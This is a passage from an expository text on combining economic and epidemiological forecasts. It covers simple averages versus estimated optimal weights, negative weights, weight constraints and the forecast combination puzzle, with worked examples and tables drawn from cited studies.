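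A later shift may affect exports and make the other forecaster less accurate. Over many such episodes, each model is accurate in some and inaccurate in others, so the average can have a lower MSE than any single model even though individual models beat it in some episodes. Weights based on past accuracy can fail because they favour a model that a shift has not yet made less accurate.

Hendry and Clements checked the argument with simulations in which the outcome depends equally on two predictors. They fitted one model to each predictor, using 20 observations. Every MSE in the table includes 0.16 from unforecastable noise. Shifts are measured in standard deviations of the predictor that shifts.

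| Correlation of the predictors | Shift | Model with the predictor that shifts | Model with the other predictor | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | None | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2.52 | 1.64 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.47 | 5.25 | 1.76 |
| −0.75 | 1 | 2.54 | 1.64 | 1.94 |

The average does extremely well in the first two rows because the predictors rise and fall together, so each model attributes part of the missing predictor's effect to its own. The true effect of each predictor is 1, but the models estimated effects of 2.13 and 1.50. Averaging the forecasts halves these to about 1.07 and 0.75, which brings the average close to the correct model. When the predictors were negatively correlated, the estimated effects were −0.12 and 0.50, and halving the larger one moves it further from the true value.

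The argument does not cover breaks that no model includes, because these push all the forecasts off in the same direction.

Aiolfi and colleagues tested how much of the advantage of averaging comes from breaks. For a range of US economic series, they compared the average forecast of 37 simple models with that of the model with the best record so far. The average's MSE was about 16% lower. In data simulated from a model of the economy without breaks, the advantage was only 3%. It rose to about 7% when they added breaks in how the series respond to the forces that drive them all. Breaks of this kind therefore account for about a third of the gap between the 3% and 16% advantages.

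### Averaging a small model with a larger one

Averaging can help even when the forecaster has the correct model and the economy is stable. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, study pairs of models in which the larger contains the smaller plus extra variables. For example, the smaller model might forecast inflation from past inflation alone, while the larger one also uses the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustainably produce.

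Suppose the output gap really does affect inflation, but only weakly. The small model's MSE then includes an amount S, because the model omits the effect. The large model's MSE includes an amount N, because a limited record gives only a rough estimate of the effect. These two errors are unrelated, so a combination with weight α on the small model has an avoidable error of

α²S + (1 − α)²N

The best weight on the small model is

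α = 1/(1 + S/N)

If S and N are both 1, the two models are equally accurate, the best weight is one half, and the simple average has an avoidable error of 0.5. With four times as much data, N falls to about 0.25. The best weight on the small model is then 20%, which gives an avoidable error of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the large model alone and 0.31 for the simple average. The case for averaging nested models is therefore strongest when the record is too short to show whether the extra variables help.

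Clark and McCracken tested this on forecasts of US core inflation, which excludes food and energy prices, from 1985 to 2006. They tried six sets of extra variables and forecast one quarter and one year ahead. The large model did worse than the small one in six of the 12 comparisons, but the simple average beat both models in all 12. In the most striking case, where the large model included the output gap and food and energy prices, its one-year-ahead MSE was 38% higher than the small model's, while the average's was 13% lower. The 12 comparisons are not independent, because they all used the same inflation series and the same small models.

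### Why not build one better model?

Critics of averaging argue that if two forecasts each contain useful information, the forecaster should build one model that uses all of it. In econometrics, one forecast "encompasses" another if the second adds nothing useful to the first. When an average beats both forecasts, neither encompasses the other, so each model is missing something, as Newbold and Granger's critics objected in 1974. In the exports and spending example, averaging lowers the best forecaster's MSE from 0.16 to 0.13, but a model with both variables would lower it to zero. According to *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?* (Huang and Lee, 2010), Robert Engle and colleagues argued in 1984 that forecasters who know both models should combine the information instead of the forecasts.

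The British output data support the critics. The constant-amount forecasts were too low on average and the constant-percentage forecasts too high, which is why combining them helped. Hendry and Clements corrected each model's forecasts by the average of its past errors. The corrected constant-percentage model had a sum of squared errors of 77, slightly lower than the earlier combination's 79, and combining it with the other corrected model, at any positive weight, did not reduce the sum further. When they changed the model to forecast the increase from the latest figure, the sum fell to 59.

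A forecaster often cannot obtain the information behind each forecast. An economist who averages the growth forecasts of RSM and three banks has four numbers, but not the models and judgement behind them. Lee's *Combining Forecasts with Many Predictors* cites a 1990 warning by Francis Diebold and Peter Pauly that pooling information is often impossible or far too expensive, particularly when forecasts are needed in real time.

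Short records are a problem even for someone who has all the data and knows which variables matter. Huang and Lee compared one correct model that uses two predictors with the average of two models that use one predictor each. Suppose both predictors have a variance of 1 and an effect of 0.3, and the noise also has a variance of 1. By their approximate formula, if the predictors are uncorrelated, the average of the two wrong models has the lower MSE when the record has fewer than about 33 observations. If the predictors have a correlation of 0.8, that threshold rises to about 340 observations, or 85 years of quarterly data. When predictors are closely related, their separate effects are hard to estimate in the two-predictor model, while each one-predictor model already captures most of both effects.

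Huang and Lee also forecast the equity premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe assets, from 12 predictors. Forecast averages with equal or nearly equal weights generally did best. They beat all the methods that pooled the predictors in one model, including those that first condensed the predictors into a few summary measures.

The correct model may also be impossible to identify. Lee quotes Marco Aiolfi and Allan Timmermann's argument that even a complicated model is at best a good approximation for a while, and that the best approximation changes over time. If it changes unpredictably, forecasters can't use past accuracy to choose the next model. This is a weaker reply to the critics, because it is more about the difficulty of choosing one existing model than of building a broader one. Hendry and Clements expect pooled information to do better than pooled forecasts when a predictor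 shifts, because the broader model would include that predictor. They also think such shifts are much more common than changes in the relationship between the predictors and the outcome.

The critics therefore have the better case when the data are available and the record is long. An economist in that position should build the broader model and compare its out-of-sample forecasts with the average.

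### Diversity in COVID-19 forecasts

If differences between models make averages more accurate, averaging varied models should work better than averaging similar ones. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues tested this in *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (2026), using data from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Independent teams sent the hub weekly forecasts of cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. The study covers Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France on 52 dates between March 2021 and March 2022.

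Each forecast consisted of a median and 11 intervals, each a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The researchers scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which rewards narrow ranges and penalises outcomes that fall outside them. For each country, and separately for cases and deaths, they formed every possible ensemble from the models with long enough records. Each ensemble's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Scores tend to be lower when there are few infections, so the researchers compared two ensembles only on dates that both covered.

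Larger ensembles were generally more accurate. Most of the improvement came from going from two models to four, after which accuracy levelled off or improved more slowly. The correlation formula implies a similar curve. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat a naive forecast that repeated the latest figure.

The gap between the best and worst ensembles also narrowed as the ensembles grew, partly because large ensembles drawn from the same set of models share many members. But the gap narrowed even among small ensembles, some of which had no members in common.

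Some small ensembles beat the ensemble of all available models, so the researchers tested whether a forecaster could have identified them in advance. At each date they selected the best 3, 5, 8 or 10 models by their scores over the previous four weeks. They combined these using means and medians, with equal weights and with more weight on the better models. Averaged over the five countries, most scores were close to the full ensemble's. For deaths, selection made forecasts worse more often than it improved them. The clearest improvement, for cases in Poland, may have been due to chance.

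Becker and colleagues measured diversity in two ways. They classified models as mechanistic (based on how infections spread), statistical, or a mixture of the two. Ensembles that combined different types did about as well as ensembles of a single type. They also measured how far apart the members' forecasts were, and this distance had no clear relationship with accuracy either.

This result is compatible with the Krogh-Vedelsby identity, although the study contrasts the two. The more varied ensembles may have had less accurate members, and the identity does not cover the medians and interval scores that the study used.

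Model type may also be a poor guide to how correlated the errors are. For example, if a new variant spreads quickly, a mechanistic model and a statistical model fitted to the same case counts may both forecast too few cases. Becker and colleagues suggest that future studies compare the models' patterns of error over time, which would be a more direct test. Their own comparison of types was also weak because there were few ensembles of a single type.

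They recommend that organisers of such projects collect about four to six models and take the unweighted median. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, reached a similar conclusion from US forecasts of influenza and COVID-19, where reliable accuracy required more than three models and each additional model helped less. The European models included no near-copies or clearly poor models, so the advice may not apply to a group that contains them, such as six fine-tuned versions of one network.

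## Optimal weights for combining forecasts

If an economist takes a simple average of forecasts from five training runs of one network and a single statistical model, the network gets five-sixths of the weight. An economist who knew the variances of the forecasts' errors and the correlations between them could choose better weights. The formulas for these optimal weights treat the variances and correlations as known, but in practice forecasters have to estimate them from past errors, and the resulting weights often do worse than equal ones.

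### Two forecasts

Suppose forecasters A and B are both unbiased. A's errors have variance a, B's have variance b, and their covariance is c, which equals the correlation multiplied by √(ab). A combination gives A a weight of w and B a weight of 1 − w. Because the weights sum to one, the combination is unbiased too, and its error is the same weighted average of the two errors. The variance of that error is

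w²a + (1 − w)²b + 2w(1 − w)c

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

2wa − 2(1 − w)b + 2(1 − 2w)c = 0

Solving for w gives the weight that Bates and Granger proposed in 1969:

w = (b − c)/(a + b − 2c)

With this weight, the combined variance is (ab − c²)/(a + b − 2c). The table applies the formulas to a case where A's error variance is 1 and B's is 4.

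| Error correlation | Weight on A | Weight on B | Variance with optimal weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 0.54 | 2.15 |

At a correlation of 0.25, the optimal weights reduce the variance from 1.50 to 0.94. Most of that improvement comes from relying less on B, since A alone has a variance of 1. B's forecast becomes useless at a correlation of 0.5, which is the ratio of A's typical error to B's. At higher correlations it becomes useful again, but with a negative weight.

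### Negative weights

At a correlation of 0.75, B's weight is −0.25. If A forecasts growth of 2.0% and B forecasts 2.8%, the combined forecast is 1.25 × 2.0 − 0.25 × 2.8 = 1.8%. This is lower than either forecast because A and B tend to err in the same direction, but B's errors are usually larger. When A is one point too high, B is on average 1.5 points too high. So if B's forecast is above A's, both are probably too high, and the best estimate is below A's.

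A combined forecast can fall outside the range of the individual ones, and many users would find it hard to defend, for example, a forecast of 1.8% combined from forecasts of 2.0% and 2.8%. In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) tried replacing any such forecast with the nearest individual one. They used forecasts from four large econometric models of real and nominal growth in US gross national product, a measure close to GDP, at horizons of one to four quarters. In the resulting eight comparisons, the replacement lowered the MSE in six and hardly changed it in the other two.

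Negative weights are also hard to estimate. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) found in *Too similar to combine?* that they arise when highly correlated forecasts with similar variances are combined, and that the estimated weights then vary widely. Suppose forecast A's error variance is 1 and forecast B's is 1.21. B's optimal weight is 0.04 if the correlation between their errors is 0.90, but −0.38 if it is 0.95. Twenty quarters of past errors are too few to distinguish these correlations reliably. Even at 0.95, the optimal combination's variance is less than 2% below A's, so there is little to gain from the negative weight. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, which Radchenko and colleagues consider reasonable but not optimal.

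### Any number of forecasts

With more forecasts, the variances and covariances form a table called the covariance matrix, Σ. It has one row and one column per forecast, with the variances on the diagonal. In the example with a correlation of 0.25, the rows are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 4).

At the optimal weights, every forecaster's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one had a lower covariance than another, moving a little weight to it would reduce the combined variance. In the example, A's covariance with the combined error is 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.94, and B's is 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 4 = 0.94. In matrix notation, Σw must be a multiple of **1**, a column of ones. Since the weights also sum to one, they must be

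w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

Here Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator. The combined variance is 1/(**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**). Bates and Granger dealt only with pairs of forecasts. Wang and colleagues credit Newbold and Granger with extending the method to larger groups in 1974.

*Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) compares the problem to choosing a portfolio. If Σ contains the covariances of investment returns, the same formula gives the minimum-variance portfolio, the mix of investments whose total return varies least. A negative weight then means short selling, which is borrowing shares and selling them. Investors often accept more variance for a higher expected return. Forecasters have no such trade-off if their forecasts are unbiased, because every combination with weights summing to one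 then has an expected error of zero. If the forecasts are biased, forecasters can subtract the combination's average error.

### When equal weights are optimal

With equal weights, the covariance between each forecaster's error and the combined error is the sum of that forecaster's row in the covariance matrix, divided by the number of forecasts. Equal weights are therefore optimal exactly when all the rows have the same sum, as Elliott proves. In the example, A's row sums to 1.5 and B's to 4.5, so A should get more weight.

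Economists already knew that equal weights are optimal when all the variances are equal and all the correlations are equal. Elliott's condition covers many other cases. For example, four equally accurate forecasters meet it if each has an error correlation of 0.4 with two of the others and 0.1 with the third. Forecasters of unequal accuracy can also meet it. Suppose three forecasters have error variances of 1, 1 and 1.4. The two more accurate ones have an error covariance of 0.6 with each other and 0.2 with the least accurate one. Every row of the covariance matrix then sums to 1.8. The least accurate forecaster should get a third of the weight because the other two forecasters' errors are more strongly correlated with each other than with its own.

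Networks of one design trained with different seeds meet the condition in expectation. Before training, an economist has no reason to expect one seed to do better than another, so every network has the same expected error variance and every pair has the same expected covariance. Statisticians call such forecasters exchangeable, and Clemen and Winkler point out that taking a simple average implicitly treats forecasters as exchangeable. In the earlier example of seed variance, each network's errors had a variance of 9 and any two networks' errors had a covariance of 6, so with five networks each row of the covariance matrix sums to 9 + 4 × 6 = 33.

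The networks are interchangeable before training, but afterward some will forecast better than others. If the differences are large and persistent, a forecaster can learn them from past errors, as Ballarin and colleagues did with adaptive weights for random networks.

The condition usually fails when a group mixes models of different designs. Suppose the economist corrects the five networks' bias and adds an unbiased statistical model. The statistical model's errors also have a variance of 9, but their covariance with each network's errors is only 4, all of it from noise in the outcome. In the error covariance matrix, each network's row then sums to 37 and the statistical model's row to 29. The statistical model's optimal weight is 34%, about twice the 17% it gets in a simple average. Using the optimal weights reduces the combined variance only slightly, from 5.9 to 5.7.

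### Weights from a regression

In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan showed that a regression of past outcomes on past forecasts can produce the same weights as Bates and Granger's formula. The regression minimises the sum of squared differences between the outcomes and the combined forecasts. If the weights must sum to one, each difference is a weighted average of the individual forecasts' errors, so the regression and the formula minimise the same quantity. With two forecasts, A and B, B's weight is the slope from a regression of the outcome minus A's forecast on B's forecast minus A's.

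Granger and Ramanathan recommended a different regression, which lets the weights add up to any number and includes an intercept, a constant that corrects the combination's average error. In their tests on quarterly forecasts of hog prices, this regression did better than one whose weights had to sum to one.

The earlier example, in which each forecaster knows only exports or only spending, shows how the extra freedom can help. The table gives the best weights under each set of rules, assuming the economist knows how growth behaves.

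| Combination | Weight on exports forecaster | Weight on spending forecaster | Intercept | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 0.130 |
| Weights sum to one | 0.69 | 0.31 | none | 0.111 |
| Any weights | 0.70 | 0.33 | none | 0.108 |
| Any weights, with intercept | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2 | 0 |

The perfect combination adds the two forecasts and uses an intercept to subtract the normal growth of 2%, which would otherwise be counted twice. Without an intercept, the weights must sum to nearly one to keep the forecasts near the right level, so allowing other sums barely helps.

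Weights that do not sum to one also carry a risk. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, explain a result that Francis Diebold published in 1988. With no intercept, the combined error is

(sum of weights − 1) × outcome + weighted sum of the individual errors

When the weights don't sum to one, part of the outcome enters the combined forecast's error. Suppose an economist fitted weights that sum to 0.9, with an intercept of 0.2, while inflation averaged 2%. If inflation then rises to 8% and stays there, the combined forecast will be 0.6 points too low every quarter, even if each individual forecast is exactly right. Making the weights sum to one removes this source of repeated errors, but others can remain. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* proposes adding a fraction of the last combined error to the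 next forecast, which raises the next forecast if the last one was too low. This correction often improved accuracy by more than combining the forecasts had.

A regression with fewer constraints has more parameters to estimate. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied to Granger and Ramanathan that restricting the weights can make predictions more accurate, and found small gains for GNP forecasts. Clemen and Winkler's results suggest that adding an intercept can reduce accuracy more than letting the weights have any sum. They fitted each regression to the previous 20 quarters. Letting the weights have any sum lowered the MSE in five of the eight comparisons, but then adding an intercept raised it in seven. The four econometric models had no statistically significant bias, so the intercept had little to correct and mostly added estimation error.

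### Ignoring the correlations

Bates and Granger also suggested ignoring the correlations and weighting each forecast in inverse proportion to its past MSE. In the two-forecaster example, this gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 0.25, the combined variance is 0.96, close to the optimal 0.94. At 0.75, it is 1.28, which is worse than using A alone.

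The shortcut never produces a negative weight, but it does not account for models that make the same errors. It would give each of the five networks and the statistical model one-sixth of the weight, because their error variances are equal.

Even so, it is often more accurate than the full formula with estimated correlations. In Clemen and Winkler's study, it had the lower MSE in seven of the eight comparisons. According to Wang and colleagues, Newbold and Granger (1974) and Winkler and Makridakis (1983) reached the same conclusion with more series and more forecasts.

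Variants of the shortcut differ in how they use past errors. Bates and Granger proposed using only the most recent errors, or giving older ones less influence, so that the weights can follow changes in accuracy. Stock and Watson raised each MSE to a power. A power of zero gives equal weights, while a power of two would raise A's weight from 0.80 to 0.94. Aiolfi and Timmermann weighted forecasts by the inverse of their rank, so the best of three gets 55% of the weight, the next 27% and the last 18%. Elliott objects that these weights fall steeply even when the forecasts are almost equally accurate.

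### What each constraint costs

Constraining the weights never improves the combination's fit to past data, but it can improve forecasts by preventing the weights from fitting chance patterns in that data. Zou and colleagues show that constraints generally increase the bias of the combined forecast but limit its variance. Requiring the weights to sum to one keeps the combination unbiased if the individual forecasts are unbiased, but the weights can still become arbitrarily large unless each is also kept between 0 and 1.

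Zou and colleagues also simulated outcomes that depended on 42 predictors plus noise with a variance of 1. They combined models that each used a few of the predictors. The table gives the MSE on new data in four of their 16 set-ups.

| Predictors | Models' predictors | Any weights | Sum to one | Each between 0 and 1 | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, uncorrelated | Separate | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 6.18 |
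| Normal, correlated | Overlapping | 1.29 | 2.59 | 1.30 | 2.26 |
| Frequent extreme values, uncorrelated | Separate | 21.9 | 24.6 | 20.6 | 25.2 |
| Frequent extreme values, uncorrelated | Overlapping | 483 | 397 | 22.6 | 28.7 |

In the top row, each model explains a separate part of the outcome, like the exports and spending forecasters, so the best combination adds the forecasts instead of averaging them. Imposing both constraints prevents this and makes the MSE about six times as large. Requiring just that the weights sum to one increases the MSE only slightly, probably because a model whose forecasts hardly vary can take a large negative weight that offsets the other weights. In the bottom row, both methods that allowed unlimited weights failed badly, even though each simulated series had 10,000 observations.

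Keeping each weight between 0 and 1 without fixing their sum gave the lowest MSE of the four options, or came within 2% of it, in all 16 set-ups. This result may not carry over directly to economic growth, because the simulated outcomes averaged zero, so weights with the wrong sum did not shift the average level of the forecasts. For a series that averages 2%, the economist would probably also need an intercept.

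Ruling out negative weights also often gives some forecasts no weight. With both constraints, the regression set between 40% and 89% of the weights to exactly zero. This helps a user who wants to explain a forecast with a few models, but it reduces the protection that comes from spreading the weight widely.

A result from portfolio theory, published by Ravi Jagannathan and Tongshu Ma in 2003, helps explain why ruling out negative weights can improve accuracy. Zou and colleagues note that when the weights sum to one, this rule has the same effect as reducing some of the entries in the covariance matrix. In the two-forecaster example with a correlation of 0.75, the rule changes B's weight from −0.25 to zero. The unconstrained formula would give the same weights if B's variance were 3 instead of 4 and the covariance were 1 instead of 1.5, a correlation of 0.58. If the true correlation is 0.75,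 the rule raises the combined variance from 0.88 to 1. But if the estimate of 0.75 came from a short record and the true correlation is closer to 0.5, the rule partly corrects the error.

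## Why equal weights often beat estimated weights

Equal weights are the tightest constraint because they leave no weights to estimate. In 2004 Stock and Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple combinations forecast better than sophisticated ones that adapt their weights to past data (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015, *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*).

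Equal weights often beat estimated weights, but only in out-of-sample forecasts. If we knew the variances and correlations of the forecast errors, the optimal weights could not do worse than equal weights, because equal weights are one of the available choices. Weights fitted by least squares also cannot do worse on the data used to fit them. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights*, explain that the out-of-sample results are surprising because estimating the weights takes only a regression with one fewer coefficient than there are forecasts, and such regressions usually work well.

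### What it costs to estimate the weights

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in weights that forecasters estimate from short records. The argument is easiest to follow with two unbiased forecasts, A and B. Let u be the error of the optimal combination, and d the difference between A's forecast and B's. If the estimated weight on A is too high by δ, the combined error is u + δd. At the optimal weight, u and d are uncorrelated, because A's and B's errors then have the same covariance with u. The combined variance is therefore

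Var(u) + δ²·Var(d)

A regression on T past outcomes misses the optimal weight by an amount whose variance is about Var(u)/(T·Var(d)). Putting this in place of δ² cancels Var(d) and leaves

Var(u) × (1 + 1/T)

Estimating weights for M forecasts from T past errors raises the error variance by about (M − 1)/T of the optimal combination's, because each forecast after the first adds one more weight to estimate. With five forecasts and 40 quarters of past errors, the increase is about 4/40, or 10%.

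| Forecasts | 20 quarters | 40 quarters | 100 quarters | 200 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 10 | 45% | 22.5% | 9% | 4.5% |

These figures understate how much error estimating the weights adds. When the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, estimation increases the error variance by exactly (M − 1)/(T − M), which is 11% for five forecasts and 40 quarters, and 90% for ten forecasts and 20 quarters. Elliott notes that the increase is larger when extreme errors are frequent or the optimal weights change over time. The increase is proportional to the whole error variance, including the unforecastable noise in the outcome, so noisier outcomes require a longer record to make estimation worthwhile.

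Equal weights have no such cost, but they miss the optimal weights by a fixed amount. Estimation pays only if that miss is larger than the typical error in the estimated weights. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts – Forty Years Later*, restates the 2009 argument this way: when forecasters are about equally accurate, the squared bias from imposing equal weights is smaller than the variance from estimating them. For two unbiased forecasts, let k be the ratio of the larger error variance to the smaller and r the error correlation. The two methods then break even at about

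T = 4k(1 − r²)/(k − 1)²

Suppose the errors of two forecasts, A and B, have a correlation of 0.5. If B's error variance is 21% larger than A's, the optimal weight on A is 59%, but it takes about 82 quarters of data before an estimated weight gives better forecasts than equal weights. If B's error variance is 50% larger, 18 quarters are enough.

Smith and Wallis tested their explanation on simulated series in which each value depends on the previous two. One forecast uses only the latest value, and the other uses only the value before it. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, ran this design a million times for each setting, estimating the weights from 30 observations each time. The table gives the variance of the combined forecast's error. Inverse-MSE weights ignore the correlation between the two forecasts' errors, while the full formula uses it.

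| Ratio of the two error variances | Equal weights | Inverse-MSE weights | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| 1.12 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 2.27 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

In the top row, equal weights are optimal, so the full formula can only increase the variance. The increase is about 4%, as the earlier calculation of the effect of estimating weights implies for the 28 past errors that 30 observations provide. In the third row, the full formula and equal weights perform equally well. The errors there have a correlation of 0.70, for which the break-even formula gives 27 past errors, close to the 28 available. In the last row, the full formula lowers the variance by 16%.

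Inverse-MSE weights lose almost nothing in the top row and achieve about nine-tenths of the full formula's gain in the last row. Smith and Wallis likewise recommend ignoring the correlations when estimating weights. Including them makes the weights vary much more from sample to sample.

### How much there is to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the optimal weights would have improved little on equal weights. Elliott measured this using forecasts of real (inflation-adjusted) GDP from 1980 onwards in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed runs quarterly. Of 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors, and few had a correlation below 0.4. Most pairs also had similar error variances.

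He then formed all 9,015 groups of three forecasters with at least 15 quarters in common. For each group, he estimated optimal weights on the first two-thirds of the record and tested them on the rest. The simple average had the lower MSE in 64% of the groups. In groups with only 15 quarters in common, he had ten quarters for estimating the weights, so estimating two of them increased the MSE by at least 20%.

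Elliott and Liao repeated the comparison on surveys from 1968 to 2019, using only groups of forecasters with more than 40 quarters in common. The simple average beat estimated weights in about half of the 6,648 groups. Estimated weights should do better with longer records, but the two studies also cover different periods. The groups in each study are not independent tests, because many of them share forecasters and all the forecasters were predicting the same GDP figures.

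Elliott also worked out how much optimal weights can improve on equal weights if the forecasters are equally accurate, no two have negatively correlated errors, and no optimal weight is negative. With three forecasters, A, B and C, the simple average's MSE is at most 11% above the optimum. It reaches 11% when A and B have uncorrelated errors and C's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs. If every error variance is 1, the optimum averages only A and B and has an MSE of 0.50, while the average of all three has an MSE of 0.56. With four forecasters the limit is 25%, reached when the fourth makes exactly the same errors as C.

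Professional forecasters' errors are usually correlated, so real gains should be smaller. If A's and B's errors have a correlation of 0.4 and the best combination still gives C no weight, the gain falls below 5%, and it takes more than 40 quarters of data to offset the error added by estimating the weights.

In their later paper, Elliott and Liao separate the noise in the outcome from the errors that forecasters add to it. They drew random sets of correlations that met the three assumptions, with the noise and each forecaster's own error equally variable. For four to seven forecasters, the vast majority of the gains from using optimal rather than equal weights were below 5%. With seven forecasters, the gain was smaller than the accuracy lost by estimating the weights in nearly all draws with 100 observations and in 90% with 200.

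The assumption about negative weights matters a great deal. The table gives the MSE with seven forecasters and weights estimated from 100 observations.

| Error correlations | Optimal weights, known | Optimal weights, estimated | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no negative optimal weights | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| Random, negative optimal weights allowed | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Only two forecasters deserve any weight | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.71 |

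Estimating the optimal weights beat the simple average by about 5% when those weights could be negative. Elliott justified ruling out negative weights partly by the good record of averaging, but the argument was meant to explain that record, so this justification is circular. The high correlations in the survey do not support ruling out negative weights either, because optimal weights turn negative when highly correlated forecasters differ even slightly in accuracy.

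The survey gives better support for the assumptions that forecasters are similarly accurate and that their errors are positively correlated. But Elliott and Liao had to use a simple autoregression to estimate what growth a fully informed forecaster would have expected. Any mistake in that estimate enters every forecaster's measured error and makes the correlations look higher than they are.

### Large groups of forecasters

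With more forecasters, there are more weights to estimate and there may be less to gain from estimating them. Suppose the noise in the outcome has a variance of 4. Each forecaster adds an error unrelated to the others', with a variance of 1 for half the group and 2 for the other half. Optimal weights count each of the more accurate forecasters twice as heavily as each of the others. With ten forecasters, optimal weights lower the MSE by 0.4%, from 4.15 under equal weights to 4.13, but estimating nine weights from 40 quarters of data raises it by about 22%. With 100 forecasters, the MSE is 4.015 under equal weights and 4.013 under optimal weights.

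Elliott proves that the two methods approach the same MSE as the group grows, provided the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the forecasters' own errors stays bounded. In practice, this means that no source of error except the noise in the outcome affects a fixed share of the group as it grows.

Near-copies break this condition. Elliott and Liao worked out the worst case for large groups in which some forecasters make almost identical errors and should get no weight, again assuming that noise and individual errors are equally variable. Optimal weights gain about 4% over equal ones when these near-copies are a fifth of the group, and close to 60% when they are four-fifths. An economist with fifty fine-tuned versions of one network and a dozen unrelated models would have close to four-fifths near-copies. But she could avoid much of the loss without estimating anything, by averaging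 the fifty versions first and treating the result as one forecast.

### Weights that vary with the forecasts

Claeskens and colleagues point out that the usual derivation of optimal weights treats them as fixed. But estimated weights are random, because different historical data would have produced different weights. If they are correlated with the forecasts, a combination of two unbiased forecasts can be biased.

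Suppose growth will be 2%. Half the time model A forecasts 2.5% and model B forecasts 1.5%, and half the time they swap, so both are right on average. Suppose also that the estimated weight on A is 0.6 when A's forecast is higher and 0.4 when it is lower. The combined forecast is then 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.1% in the first case and 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.1% in the second. It is always 0.1 percentage points too high, even though the weight on A averages 0.5. In general, when both forecasts are right on average, the bias of the combined forecast equals the covariance between A's weight and the difference between A's forecast and B's.

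Forecasters usually fit their models and their weights to the same data, so some covariance between the weights and the forecasts is plausible. Simulations by Claeskens and colleagues clearly showed the extra variance from random weights that Smith and Wallis identified, but they found a negligible bias. Their design could hardly have produced a bias, because their series are symmetric around zero. Reversing the sign of every observation would reverse the forecasts and leave the weights unchanged, so the covariance is zero. The size of the bias in real forecasts therefore remains an open question. An intercept can remove the bias, but it also has to be estimated.

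### When the best weights change

So far we have assumed that the optimal weights stay the same over time. After a structural break, weights estimated from past errors can be wrong no matter how many errors are used to estimate them.

In the earlier example of a slow and a fast model, average growth falls from 3% to 1%. Before the fall, the optimal weight on the slow model is 100%. An economist who learned this weight from ten stable years and kept using it would have an expected MSE of 5.00 in the four years after the year of the fall, compared with 2.25 for the simple average. The optimal weight on the slow model in those years is only 20%, so the simple average's 50% is also wrong, but closer.

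Estimating the weights from recent errors only, as Bates and Granger proposed, increases the estimation error. Using the last ten years instead of the last forty multiplies (M − 1)/T by four. Using the whole record keeps this error low, but if the optimal weights have changed, the regression estimates roughly their average over the period, which may not suit either the past or the present.

### What forecasters did before averaging

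Qian and colleagues argue that the evidence for equal weights partly reflects how researchers chose the forecasts. Economists often use statistical criteria to discard weak models before combining the rest, and professional forecasters presumably do the same privately before answering a survey. The forecasts that remain are similar in quality, which favours equal weights. Qian and colleagues also suspect publication bias, because researchers are less likely to draw attention to the simple average when it does badly.

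They therefore reject the common description of the simple average as robust. Adding one poor or redundant forecast can change its accuracy considerably. Suppose growth consists of a predictable part and noise, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster knows the predictable part exactly and another always forecasts average growth. The first has an MSE of 1.00, while the average of the two has an MSE of 1.25, however much data is available, because it halves the predictable part.

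The example also illustrates their distinction between trying to match the best forecast and trying to beat it with a combination. Trying to match the best forecast adds an unavoidable error that grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasts, whereas the error added by trying to find the best combination grows almost in proportion to that number when the record is long. A method that looks for the best combination incurs this larger error even when there is nothing to gain from combining, which can make the simple average look good by comparison.

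### Tests that cannot tell the difference

Some of the puzzle may come from the tests researchers use. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, simulated the same kind of series as Smith and Wallis. They fitted the models and weights on half of each sample and used the other half to test whether the fitted combination was significantly more accurate than equal weights. When the best weight on the first forecast was 0.25, the test detected the advantage less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations, which is 250 years of quarterly data.

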